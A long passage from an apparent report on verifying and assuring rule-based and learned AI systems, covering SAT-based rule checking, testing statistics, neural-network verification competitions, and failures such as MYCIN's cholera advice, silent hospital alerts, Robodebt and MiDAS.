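3. Before the medium-item rule fires, a bag holds at most 11 medium items, or 22 pounds. Afterwards it also holds at most 24 pounds.
4. The small-item rule can add to a bag that already holds 14 small items and weighs 28 pounds, since the bag isn't full until it holds 24. The bag then reaches 30 pounds and may break.

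If all three rules had passed, the proof would have covered orders of any length. The failure at step 4 shows which rule is faulty and when it is dangerous. The rules use "full" to mean a bag has no room left, but small items can be heavy for their size. The developers could buy stronger bags or limit the weight directly.

Few people had applied such proofs to working expert systems by 1994. Preece knew of only one success on an industrial scale, at IBM. The other proofs involved toy problems such as noughts and crosses, and even those took great effort. Developers also had trouble writing the formal specifications that the proofs required.

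### Checking Mercedes orders

Car configuration was a more promising application because manufacturers already had their rules in logical form. *Formal methods for the validation of automotive product configuration data*, by Sinz, Kaiser and Küchlin, describes BIS, a checker they built for DaimlerChrysler. The company's Mercedes C-Class had more than 1,000 options, and on average the company built over 30,000 cars before two orders were identical. One vehicle could contain up to 15,000 parts.

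The company's existing system, Dialog, processed each order in three steps:

1. It added options that the order implied.
2. It checked whether the factory could build the car.
3. It selected the parts.

Each step used rules written as logical formulas. The company constantly edited these rules as it introduced and withdrew models and parts, and it found that people could not keep thousands of rules free of errors.

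Errors in the rules were expensive. If a rule was too strict, Dialog could reject a car that the factory was able to build, and the company lost the sale. If a rule was too loose, Dialog could accept a car that couldn't be built, and the order could stop the assembly line. An error in a parts rule could leave the factory without a part it needed or with parts it couldn't use.

BIS used a SAT solver to check the rules without processing any orders. For example, it could check whether each option appeared in at least one buildable car. Suppose the rules for a tow bar are:

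1. A tow bar requires reinforced suspension.
2. Reinforced suspension is not available with the sports package.
3. For marketing reasons, the company sells the tow bar only with the sports package.

No two of these rules contradict each other. But if a car has a tow bar, rules 1 and 3 require both reinforced suspension and the sports package, a combination that rule 2 forbids. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable when the solver assumes a tow bar, which means the company has advertised an option that nobody can buy. An unsatisfiable formula reveals the fault here because the engineers want at least one such car to exist, whereas in Rushby's example a satisfiable formula revealed it.

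An answer of "unsatisfiable" doesn't help much when it comes from thousands of rules, so BIS reported a minimal set of rules responsible for the failure, like the minimal conflict sets that help a customer choose a heater. Sinz and colleagues considered this essential because experienced staff had already removed most errors from the Mercedes rules, and a failed check usually involved an unusual combination that was hard for people to trace.

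Speed also mattered, because staff had to wait while BIS checked thousands of statements. The formulas were so large that converting them to the standard input form for SAT solvers took about as long as solving them. Sinz and colleagues wrote a solver that worked on the original formulas, which also made its explanations easier to match to the company's rules.

Companies can also check for gaps on this scale. Sinz and Küchlin (2006) built HelpChecker for manuals assembled from small pieces of text according to each product's options. The program helps writers find gaps and checks that every valid product gets the help text it needs, which a tester could confirm only by trying every product.

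Walter (2018) describes SAT-based checks as established in the car industry, where a single model type from a German premium manufacturer could have up to 10⁸⁰ configurations. No one could build or test that many cars, so the checks provide evidence that testing could not.

The checks apply to a model of the ordering system, not the running software. Sinz and colleagues left out details of how Dialog processed its rules, such as the order in which it added options, and refer to separate work that justifies this simplification. A programming error in Dialog could therefore cause a wrong order even if every rule passed. Sinz and colleagues also warn that successful checks don't guarantee correct product data, and they see BIS mainly as a sophisticated way to find errors.

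### What testing adds

Tests run the whole program, so they can reveal faults that a model of the rules leaves out. Experts can also judge the results when nobody has written a specification for them. Digital tested R1 by having experts examine the configurations it produced.

According to Rushby, the formal evaluation of R1 used 50 cases, and MYCIN's used only 10. He attributes such small numbers to the cost of experts' time. He argues that the tests seemed designed to show that a program could perform like an expert, rather than to find out how often it performed badly.

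Fifty correct results would not rule out a substantial error rate. A program that gets 6 per cent of its orders wrong still has a chance of about 1 in 22 of getting 50 random orders right. Rarer faults are even easier to miss. If a fault affects one order in 200, there is a 78 per cent chance that none of the 50 orders will reveal it. Such a fault may be tolerable in computer orders, since someone can send the missing part later, but a fatal drug interaction in one patient in 200 would not be.

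More carefully chosen tests can find more faults for the same effort. Rushby proposes that every rule should fire in at least one test. A stricter standard also requires at least one test per rule in which that rule doesn't fire, to check that its conditions exclude the cases they should. McDermott's 20 sample orders for R1 failed the first standard, because nearly a third of the rules never fired. But even the stricter standard covers each rule separately, so it can miss conflicts between rules. The transplant rules would meet it if one test patient had an infected wound, another had kidney disease and a third had neither, but these tests wouldn't reveal the contradiction because no patient had both conditions.

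Rushby also recommends changing each test case slightly and seeing whether the result changes dramatically. This gets more tests out of each expensive case, since an expert needs to examine only the surprising results. A large change may be correct, for example when a patient's blood count crosses the threshold for "low", but someone should be able to explain it.

After every edit, a computer can also rerun old cases and compare the results with the ones experts approved, without an expert's help. These regression tests catch edits that accidentally change earlier results, but they also preserve any mistake the experts approved the first time.

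### A consistent rule that is false

If someone had typed 350 instead of 250 in ONCOCIN's rule 80, the checker's table would still show one rule for C1, with no conflict and no gap. The program would terminate, and the order of the rules wouldn't matter, but every patient in C1 would get 40 per cent too much of a chemotherapy drug.

Static checkers can't find this kind of error because they only compare the rules with each other. Preece describes this as a fundamental limit of anomaly checkers, which contain no information about the real world. SAT solvers have the same limit unless someone gives them a separate requirement. If the specification capped the dose at 300, a solver could find the error, but it would still miss a mistaken dose of 290.

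Comparing two rules sometimes exposes a false one, but the checker can't identify which one is wrong. Suppose rules 67 and 667 contain the same mistake. The checker reports them as redundant, as it did when both were correct. If an editor then corrects only rule 67, the checker reports a conflict. An engineer who then restores the old version of rule 67 will remove the conflict but bring back the wrong dose.

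A missing condition is just as hard to detect. ONCOCIN's checker built its table's columns from the conditions that appeared in the rules. If kidney function also affected the safe dose but no rule mentioned it, the table would have no column for it and the checker would report no gap. COVER has the same weakness, because it uses the existing rules to determine which facts belong together.

People need information from outside the rule base to find false rules and missing conditions. They can hold a walk-through, in which a specialist, a knowledge engineer and a tester go through the rules together in detail. Rushby suggests also examining the model of the subject behind the rules, since a mistake there can affect many rules. For ONCOCIN, the reviewers could compare each dose with the written treatment protocol and would notice that 350 should be 250. If the protocol itself set the dose too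 high, the rule would match it, and the error would first show up in its effects on patients.

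## How much can be proved about a learned system?

The checkers in the previous section worked on rules, which are statements about named things such as doses and tow bars. A neural network has parameters, which engineers can't search for a contradiction or a missing condition. But they can test the network on many cases and calculate how often it might fail, or prove that it behaves as required for every input in a stated region. Some learning methods produce rules, which engineers can check much as they check hand-written ones.

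### What a run of clean tests supports

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the cases it meets in use. If testers draw n cases independently from the same mix, the chance that none of them fails is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To bound the failure rate p with 95 per cent confidence, the testers find the value of p at which n tests would have only a 5 per cent chance of producing no failures. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the testers can therefore claim a failure rate below 0.1 per cent. A single failure in those tests would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.16 per cent.

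The formula doesn't depend on what is inside the system, so it applies equally to a rule base and a neural network. But the choice of test cases matters a great deal. Bloomfield and Rushby's technical report *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025) lists the conditions. Testers have to sample at random from the operational profile, which is the mix of situations in actual use, and trying the system "randomly" doesn't achieve this. The test equipment has to reproduce the real environment, each result has to be judged correctly, and the future has to resemble the past.

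Suppose 30 of the 3,000 test patients were children. The tests then support a bound of about 10 per cent for children, so a children's hospital couldn't rely on the 0.1 per cent figure. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes this as a frequent problem with medical imaging systems, which may learn from a university hospital's patients and then serve a very different group, such as military veterans. Learned systems are especially prone to this problem because fitting tends to reduce errors on common cases even when that increases errors on rare ones.

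The bound also fails if an attacker searches for the one bad input in a thousand, because that input isn't sampled from the operational profile. Attackers can make a network misclassify an image with changes too small for a person to see, or a real traffic sign with small stickers.

### Why rare failures need more than tests

In commercial aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than about once in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is only about even. Even odds of a billion hours without a failure would therefore require around 115,000 years of failure-free testing. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century, and the 3/n bound would require three times as long.

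Engineers can certify aircraft sooner because they also examine the design. If reviewers are 95 per cent confident that a system contains no faults, then n hours without a failure can support a prediction of about 10n more. The few copies of a new system might need to run for 100,000 hours between them in the first year, so the system would need 10,000 hours of testing without a failure. Each year's experience then supports a prediction for the next. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, has criticised this approach when it rests on testing and experience alone. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that early users bear more risk, but consider it acceptable if the examination of the design has justified the initial confidence.

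A readable design can greatly reduce the testing a system needs, but only if reviewers have good grounds for their confidence in it. Simple checking programs found faults in finished rule bases, which suggests that reviewers of expert systems often lacked such grounds.

### Proving a property of a neural network

A proof starts from a region of inputs and a requirement on the outputs. A verifier, a program that searches for such proofs, may prove that every input in the region produces an output that meets the requirement, find a counterexample, or run out of time.

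Many networks consist of units that multiply their inputs by parameters, add the results, and output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a network with two units takes a number x between −1 and 1. Unit A outputs x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Unit B outputs −x if x is negative and zero otherwise. The network outputs A + B, and an engineer wants to prove that this sum never exceeds 1.5.

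1. The verifier works out a range for each unit. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2, which isn't enough for a proof.
2. It splits the region in two. If x is zero or more, B is zero and the output is at most 1. If x is negative, A is zero and the output is again at most 1.
3. Both halves meet the requirement, so the proof covers every x in the region, including values that no tester would try.

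The rough bound failed because it allowed A and B to reach 1 together, which no value of x can cause. Splitting removes such impossible combinations, but each unit that could be either on or off may double the number of cases. With 300 such units there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid checking most of them individually, because many units stay on or off throughout a small region and one rough bound can settle a large group of cases at once.

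No known method avoids this growth for every network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes test networks that encode logical formulas of the kind SAT solvers handle. Such a network can produce a particular output only if its formula is satisfiable. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve all of these formulas quickly, which no known SAT solver can do.

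### From aircraft advice to image classifiers

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 units, five inputs describing the positions and movements of the aircraft, and five outputs, the lowest of which determines the advice. A requirement might be that the output for "no turn" is never the lowest when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Researchers wrote ten requirements. Four are checked on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. By 2025, the annual verification competition allowed 116 seconds for each check.

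ACAS Xu suits this method because its inputs are few and have a physical meaning, so people can state a dangerous situation in terms of distance and speed. Image classifiers have thousands of inputs, none of which means much alone. Engineers usually settle for local robustness, which requires the answer for a given image to stay the same when every pixel value changes by no more than a small amount ε:

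∀x′: ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε → class(x′) = class(x)

Here x is the original image, x′ is an altered one, and ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single value. Even a tiny ε allows far more images than anyone could test. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each can stay the same or move one step up or down on a scale of 0 to 255, there are 3³⁰⁷² versions, a number with 1,466 digits.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The best verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94 per cent. It proved the requirement in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but only 18 questions concerned it, so the overall score reveals little about networks of that size. The proposers also chose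 questions to suit the time limits and sometimes removed those that were too easy, so the questions weren't a random sample.

Larger experiments on six image classifiers give a clearer picture of the limits. Researchers had trained these networks specifically to make robustness easier to prove, and α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network. The results for three of them were:

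| Images and permitted change (ε) | Correct on original images | Correct, with proof of robustness | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object), 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object), 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 questions remained undecided. The two CIFAR-10 rows also suggest that training for robustness can reduce accuracy. The network trained to tolerate larger changes gave the right answer much less often, even on unaltered images.

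Language models use a design called the transformer, and the competition includes two small transformers that classify images. The proposers limited them to two or three layers and roughly 70,000 parameters because transformers are difficult to verify. A language model with 7 billion parameters is 100,000 times larger. The National Academies report concludes that available proof methods don't scale to large, deep networks, so engineers have to rely on testing.

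### What a proof of robustness leaves out

A robustness proof covers one image and small variations of it. If engineers prove robustness for 200 photographs of stop signs, the next stop sign a driver meets will almost certainly fall outside the range of all 200 proofs. The proof also doesn't establish that the network's answer is right. A network can be robust at a photograph of a stop sign even if it classifies that photograph, and every small variation of it, as a speed limit sign.

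Bloomfield and Rushby argue that people need accurate perception, rather than robustness, from a system that perceives the world, and that accurate perception depends on more than one classifier. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its classification of her kept switching between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", so the tracking program never correctly predicted her path. A proof that each classifier was stable under tiny pixel changes wouldn't have addressed how the car combined their answers over time.

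Verifiers can also be wrong. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is harder to check. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. One set of questions consists entirely of requirements with hidden counterexamples, so any claimed proof exposes a bug in the verifier. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the computer running the network rounds its numbers. The organisers hope to eventually require verifiers to produce proofs that can be checked separately.

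### Requirements that nobody can write for a language model

A faster verifier wouldn't be enough for a large language model, because a proof also needs the requirement written as a formula. The allergy property from an earlier section used the symbol "Recommends(p, d)", which a rule-based program adds to working memory when it recommends a drug. A language model produces text, and searching that text for a drug's name wouldn't reliably show whether the model recommended the drug. "Give her what her brother had last time" may recommend amoxicillin without naming it, and "never give this patient amoxicillin" advises against it.

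Engineers can state formally that an answer must contain fewer than 200 words, follow a data format or omit the word "amoxicillin". None of these requirements is equivalent to "do not recommend a penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it", and nobody has a formula that identifies exactly which texts make such a recommendation. The National Academies report describes the same difficulty in computer vision, where it isn't clear how to specify that an image contains a car. Designers can avoid the problem by making the model enter a drug code in a form, because a separate program can check the code.

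The inputs are just as hard to describe. A requirement might cover every way of asking a certain question, but nobody can list them all. Kaulen and colleagues include a partial solution for small sentence classifiers, for uses such as recognising when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human:

1. A program generates variations of a sentence that should keep its meaning.
2. A language model turns each variation into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
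3. The engineers draw the smallest box that contains all these embeddings, which have 30 dimensions.
4. The verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the right label throughout the box.

The classifiers have only about 4,000 parameters, and the proof doesn't cover the much larger model that produces the embeddings. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The box may also contain points that match no sentence or that match a sentence with a different meaning.

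Developers could also train a second network to recognise harmful text, and require that the first network never give an answer the second one flags. This produces a formula, but the formula inherits every mistake of the second network. In practice, developers specify what a learned component should do mainly by giving it examples. According to the National Academies report, such a specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example for every possible input. Safety then depends on the assumption that the system will respond sensibly to cases between its examples.

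### Rules that a program learns

A learned system can be a set of rules rather than a network. In inductive logic programming, a program learns rules in the same kind of logic that people use to write rules by hand. It starts with background knowledge, positive examples that the rules must explain and negative examples that they must exclude. It then searches for a short set of rules that fits.

Suppose the background knowledge contains patients' allergies and the class to which each drug belongs. The examples are:

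- Ann, who is allergic to penicillins, reacted badly to amoxicillin.
- Cara, who is allergic to sulfonamides, reacted badly to sulfamethoxazole, which is a sulfonamide.
- Ben, who is allergic to latex, took amoxicillin without trouble.
- Ann took ibuprofen without trouble.

"Amoxicillin is unsafe" fails because of Ben, and "every drug is unsafe for a patient with a drug allergy" fails because Ann tolerated ibuprofen. One rule fits all four examples:

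RecordedAllergy(p, c) ∧ BelongsTo(d, c) → Unsafe(p, d)

This matches the condition that people wrote by hand in the allergy property. A doctor can read it and a solver can check it in exactly the same way, although no person wrote it. Inductive logic programming differs from deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, in several ways that affect safety:

| | Inductive logic programming | Deep learning |
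|---|---|---|
| Specification | Developers can add a requirement as a logical statement that the learned rules must not contradict | Developers usually add a penalty during training, which gains elsewhere can outweigh |
| Robustness | Renaming a term or repeating an example makes no difference, but one wrong example can change the rules completely | Small random changes usually matter little, but deliberately chosen ones can change the answer |
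| Verification | Standard logical methods often give a quick answer, though hard cases exist | Proofs cover limited regions and modest networks |
| Editing | A person can add, correct or delete one rule | Developers usually have to retrain, and can't easily confine the effect |
| Interpretability | People can read each rule, though the program may invent terms with no obvious meaning | People can't read the parameters and need separate tools to explain an answer |

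A single recording error can show the weakness in robustness. Suppose a clerk wrongly records that Ann took amoxicillin without trouble. Cara's reaction is then the only positive example, and the shortest rule that fits is "sulfamethoxazole is unsafe for everyone". The program would let Ann have amoxicillin. A doctor who read the rule would probably see that something was wrong, but a similar error in a network's training data would leave no such visible sign.

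The guarantees also don't hold for every version. Versions that tolerate errors in the examples or attach probabilities to rules can violate requirements that a stricter learner would meet. Developers can also restrict the search so tightly that they have practically written the answer themselves.

The method's main limitation is that it needs facts already expressed as symbols, such as drug classes and recorded allergies, so it is of little use for photographs or speech. Deep learning has also overtaken it in some fields where it once did well, including protein structure prediction. Combining neural networks with logic may extend its range, but a rule that depends on a network's output is only as reliable as that output. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the two approaches have complementary strengths but do not think combining them solves the assurance problem.

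Learned rules are therefore most practical in the narrow, well-described domains where people could also have written the rules by hand. In those domains, readability depends on the form of the knowledge, not on whether a person or a learning algorithm produced it.

### When there are too many rules to understand

Hand-written systems are also readable only up to a point, because nobody can keep thousands of rules in mind. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each of R1's 3,500 rules could read them all once in about 117 hours, which is feasible. But those rules form more than 6 million pairs, and checking them at one minute per pair would take about 50 years of full-time work. The contradiction about the transplant patient involved four rules, and there are some 7 billion groups of just three.

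Bloomfield and Rushby say such hidden inconsistencies and gaps are one reason the expert systems of the 1980s went out of favour. They say newer rule-based AI uses better technology but presents largely the same challenge. They discuss it alongside machine learning as a problem for assurance.

An unreadable system can have stronger evidence behind it than a readable one. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters that no pilot could interpret, but verifiers can prove that certain statements about its advice hold for every situation in a given region. Digital's experts could read all of R1's rules but still had to judge the program from samples of its output.

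Readable rules have two advantages however large the rule base is, because neither requires anyone to understand all of it. The rules' terms have meanings, so people can state requirements in the same terms and have a solver search for violations. An expert who finds a wrong dose can also correct that rule directly, although someone then has to check how the change affects the other rules. Both advantages are lost if the rules use obscure terms or depend on the order in which they fire.

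### How much understanding does safety require?

For the most critical systems, Bloomfield and Rushby require "near-complete understanding" of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. This includes showing that nothing in the program beyond its requirements can do unacceptable harm. In a conventional program, engineers can trace parts of the program to requirements and examine whatever is left over. Nobody derived a neural network's individual parameters from requirements, so engineers cannot separate them in this way.

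They consider this level of understanding infeasible for current machine learning. They think researchers' success in linking some groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts is still far from sufficient, and they regard proposals for AI with guaranteed safety as speculative. They recommend trusting learned components as little as possible and surrounding them with simpler systems that engineers can understand.

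How strict this position is depends on the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby associate weak assurance with a failure rate of about one in a thousand and strong assurance with about one in a billion. Three thousand tests without a failure can support the weak level, so a learned system that recommends heaters could qualify without anyone understanding its parameters, if its designers exclude the dangerous choices. A rule base with thousands of interacting rules would also be hard to assure at the strong level, because reading the rules falls far short of understanding them completely.

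The National Academies report addresses a different practical problem, how to engineer machines for what it calls open worlds, where new kinds of vehicle, object or disease keep appearing. The report accepts that learned perception will never be perfect and calls for changes throughout the engineering process. Engineers would test for gaps in coverage and for false clues, such as the snowy backgrounds that helped one system tell bears from dogs. The finished system would have to detect unfamiliar things, and its developers would have to collect new data, retrain it and verify it again.

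Detecting unfamiliar inputs is itself unreliable. A network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so it may classify a new object as familiar if the object differs in some other way. A fixed rule base has the same weakness when no variable represents an important condition, as with the towels on the heater. A rule base also can't replace the network in many open-world tasks. People can easily write "brake if a pedestrian is in the road", but they have never managed to write rules that reliably recognise a pedestrian from camera pixels.

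## How do fixed rule bases cause harm?

A rule base can pass every check described so far and still give dangerous advice. Documented cases point to four causes: the rules omit something important, something outside them changes, a wrong rule affects everyone it covers, or people misuse the output. Each has a remedy, but the evidence that these remedies work is stronger for some than for others.

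### Cholera and the edge of MYCIN's knowledge

MYCIN advised on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. McCarthy (1984), in *SOME EXPERT SYSTEM NEED COMMON SENSE*, describes a case just outside that range. If a user told the program that a patient had the cholera bacterium in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the course ended, because cholera causes diarrhoea so severe that a patient can die of dehydration within hours. Fluids therefore matter more than antibiotics.

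The problem with this advice came from what MYCIN's rules could not express. The program's variables could stand for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not for illness, death or even patients, although it collected many facts about the patient being treated. Nobody could have used these variables to write the rule "first treat whatever will kill the patient soonest". Because none of the rules behind the advice was false, a specialist who read every rule might have approved them all.

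MYCIN handled unfamiliar bacteria more safely than it handled cholera. Scientists came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, and if a user entered the bacterium that causes it, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response". McCarthy calls this stubborn, but a refusal at least leads the physician to look for advice elsewhere. MYCIN accepted the cholera case because it checked only whether the bacterium's name was on its list, not whether the case belonged to its field.

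The example harmed no one, because MYCIN never went into routine use, and a physician would presumably have known to treat the diarrhoea. When McCarthy asked experts whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors, some said yes, provided that someone kept its database current. Others thought it was far from usable because it couldn't detect when a case was beyond its limits. Within its field, the program scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists, but those scores didn't measure the quality of its advice on cholera.

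### Why nobody can list every exception

A designer could add a cholera rule, but the rule base would still have other gaps. For example, the rule "if a drug kills the bacterium, prescribe the drug" fails if the patient is allergic, is vomiting too much to keep tablets down, takes another drug that reacts with it, or will die of something else first. Each exception can have its own exceptions. A rule about the real world holds only under conditions that nobody can write out in full, which McCarthy called the qualification problem.

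Combinations of circumstances are harder for a rule author to anticipate than single ones. If 30 circumstances might matter to a prescription, there are 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. Most are harmless, but the author has to think of a combination before judging whether it is harmful.

Rushby quotes the software engineer David Parnas, who observed that rules obtained by studying people are "inconsistent, incomplete, and inaccurate". Developers then add a rule whenever they meet a case the existing rules don't handle, and Parnas thought the resulting programs were usually poorly understood and hard to predict. R1 grew this way, and its early mistakes led to some missing parts at Digital, but similar mistakes in a hospital system could harm patients.

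### What hospital systems miss

Doctors in many hospitals enter prescriptions on a computer, which checks each order against a rule base and warns of dangers such as allergies. Hospitals can measure how much the system misses by entering dangerous prescriptions for invented patients and recording whether it warns them.

*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen et al., 2020) analysed tests of this kind from more than 2,000 American hospitals. The average hospital's system caught 54 per cent of the dangerous orders in 2009 and 66 per cent in 2018, so it still missed about a third. In 2018, systems caught about 86 per cent of the problems that need only basic checks, such as a recorded allergy, but about 46 per cent of those that need more knowledge of the patient, such as a dose too high for someone with weak kidneys.

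These results are now eight years old, and many hospitals have changed their software since. They also don't show that the hospitals lacked the necessary rules. A hospital may have bought a rule and then switched it off because it produced too many warnings, which has the same effect on the patient as not having the rule.

Another weakness of invented orders is that they include only dangers their writers already know about. *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors* avoids this by using real errors in children's prescriptions that the ordering software had helped to cause. Five years after the hospital introduced the software, pharmacists entered those orders in a test copy to find out whether it now guarded against the errors. They graded the protection from none to a "hard stop", which prevents the prescriber from continuing. If a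 prescriber had once picked the wrong item from a menu, removing that item counted as protection.

Such tests are the best available remedy for missing knowledge, together with a rule that makes the program refuse cases outside its field. With such a rule, MYCIN could have rejected any infection outside the blood and the membranes around the brain. Hospital scores rose by about 12 percentage points, which suggests that known gaps can be closed. Hospitals were also replacing their software, however, so the rise doesn't show that testing closed the gaps. The scores are also based on invented orders, so they don't measure how many patients were saved.

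### XCON and the cost of constant change

Adding the missing rules creates a maintenance problem. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that R1, by then called XCON, had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. Bobrow and colleagues had given a figure of about 3,500 rules a year earlier, so the two counts probably refer to different dates or include different rules.

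Changing half of 6,200 rules each year means changing 3,100, or about 60 a week. Each edit can also affect how a rule interacts with the others. After a year, roughly 14 million of the 19 million possible pairs would contain at least one changed rule, so three-quarters of any pairwise review would be out of date.

XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change. In response, Digital was writing a successor, XCON-in-RIME, in a new rule-based language called RIME. Soloway and colleagues assessed whether RIME could make maintenance easier while the successor was still being written, so they couldn't show whether it would stay manageable after years of edits.

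XCON's knowledge base did not change while the program ran, but people replaced much of its content over a few years. A company that relies on such a system because its rules are fixed therefore depends on how well people edit those rules.

### Alerts that fell silent

Rules can also fail when nobody edits them. Adam Wright, a specialist in medical informatics, and his colleagues investigated four faults in the alerts of a large Boston hospital for a paper published in 2016. Each had a different origin:

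- An alert reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. Another system changed the drug's internal code, but the rule went on looking for the old one, so the alert stopped working.
- An alert about testing young children for lead stopped after somebody accidentally edited its rule.
- An upgrade to the medical records software set off a large number of false alerts.
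- A fault in an outside drug classification led an alert to suggest drugs such as aspirin for patients who were already taking one.

Only the lead alert failed because of a change to its own rule. The amiodarone fault went unnoticed for years. When an alert fails to appear, the doctor sees no sign of a fault and will usually assume that no warning is needed.

The researchers also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospitals' clinical software. Of those who replied, 93 per cent had experienced at least one such malfunction, and two-thirds experienced them at least once a year. *WHERE DOES RESPONSIBILITY LIE?*, a legal analysis of flawed clinical software, quotes the team's conclusion that malfunctions are widespread and that hospitals' testing and monitoring are inadequate for catching them before they reach users. The survey was small, and officers who had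 seen a malfunction may have been more likely to reply, so the rate across all hospitals may be lower.

A larger collection from 2018 covered 68 malfunctions at 14 American sites. The most common causes were mistakes in building an alert, mistakes in its underlying idea, and new terms or codes that the rule didn't recognise. Many malfunctions produced false alarms, and missed warnings were also common.

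Some rules fail because the lists they depend on are wrong or out of date. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases involving the route by which a patient takes a drug, such as by mouth or as eye drops. Suppose an alert warns about two drugs that interact in the bloodstream, and fires only for a list of routes that carry a drug into the blood. If the list wrongly includes eye drops, the alert will fire when there is little danger. If the hospital adds a code for drugs given through a feeding tube and nobody updates the list, the alert will miss them. Wright and colleagues found both false alarms and missed warnings, and a common cause was including routes that don't deliver a drug to the whole body.

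### Watching how often a rule fires

The usual defence is change control, in which engineers identify the rules that a change could affect and retest them before it goes live. For the amiodarone alert, they would have needed a record showing that the rule used the drug's code. They could also have kept a test patient record that should trigger the alert, and run it after every change to any connected system.

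A safeguard that takes less work is to count how often each rule fires. Suppose an alert fires 40 times in an average week. If the cases are independent, the weekly count will typically vary by about six (the square root of 40), so a fall to 10 is a clear sign of trouble. A slow decline is harder to see. If a new drug code applies only to new prescriptions, the count may drop by one or two a week as old prescriptions run out. Comparing each week with the previous one would miss this, so the hospital needs to compare each week with a fixed baseline.

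Counting how often an alert fires is a poor way to detect faults in alerts that rarely fire. An alert that fires once a month on average has about a one in seven chance of not firing in a given two-month period, even if it is working properly. The rarest alerts may also be the ones that warn of the worst dangers. Counting also can't reveal that an alert was wrong from the start, because the baseline count is wrong too.

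Wright's group found malfunctions by analysing firing rates, but user reports revealed more of the 68 faults than any other source. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* notes that hospitals may also need to recheck alerts when clinical recommendations, working practices or their own policies change. A firing rate won't reveal an alert that still fires as designed but gives outdated advice.

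### Robodebt's arithmetic

A rule that fires reliably can do more damage than one that fails, because it applies the same mistake to everyone it covers. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, calculated whether people had received too much in welfare payments. Those payments depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held only totals for longer periods, often a whole year. If a person didn't supply payslips or other evidence, the system spread the total evenly:

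assumed fortnightly income = annual income ÷ 26

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income while claiming. The formula spreads her annual income of $26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 for each one, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If each dollar above $100 reduced her benefit by 50 cents (an invented rate), the system would calculate an overpayment of $450 for each fortnight she claimed and bill her $5,850 in total, although she owed nothing.

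The formula gives the right answer for people with steady earnings, and the program applied it correctly. A check for conflicts or gaps would have found none. The rule was wrong because many people who claim unemployment benefits have irregular incomes, which is often why they need to claim.

In late 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that an averaged income was not a lawful basis for such a debt. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge recorded that the government had wrongly claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected roughly $751 million of it. In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, concluded that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm" (quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, 2025). It also criticised careless design and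 the suppression of concerns.

### MiDAS and the unanswered letter

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared the earnings reported by claimants and employers. It also spread earnings evenly over weeks in which the claimant might not have worked. If the figures didn't match, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire. A claimant who didn't reply within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount on top of repayment.

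The harm came from how MiDAS handled missing facts. It treated an unanswered questionnaire as evidence of an intention to deceive, much as the anaemia program counted an unexamined spleen as normal. But some claimants had stopped using the online account where the agency sent the questionnaire, often because they had found work and no longer claimed benefits.

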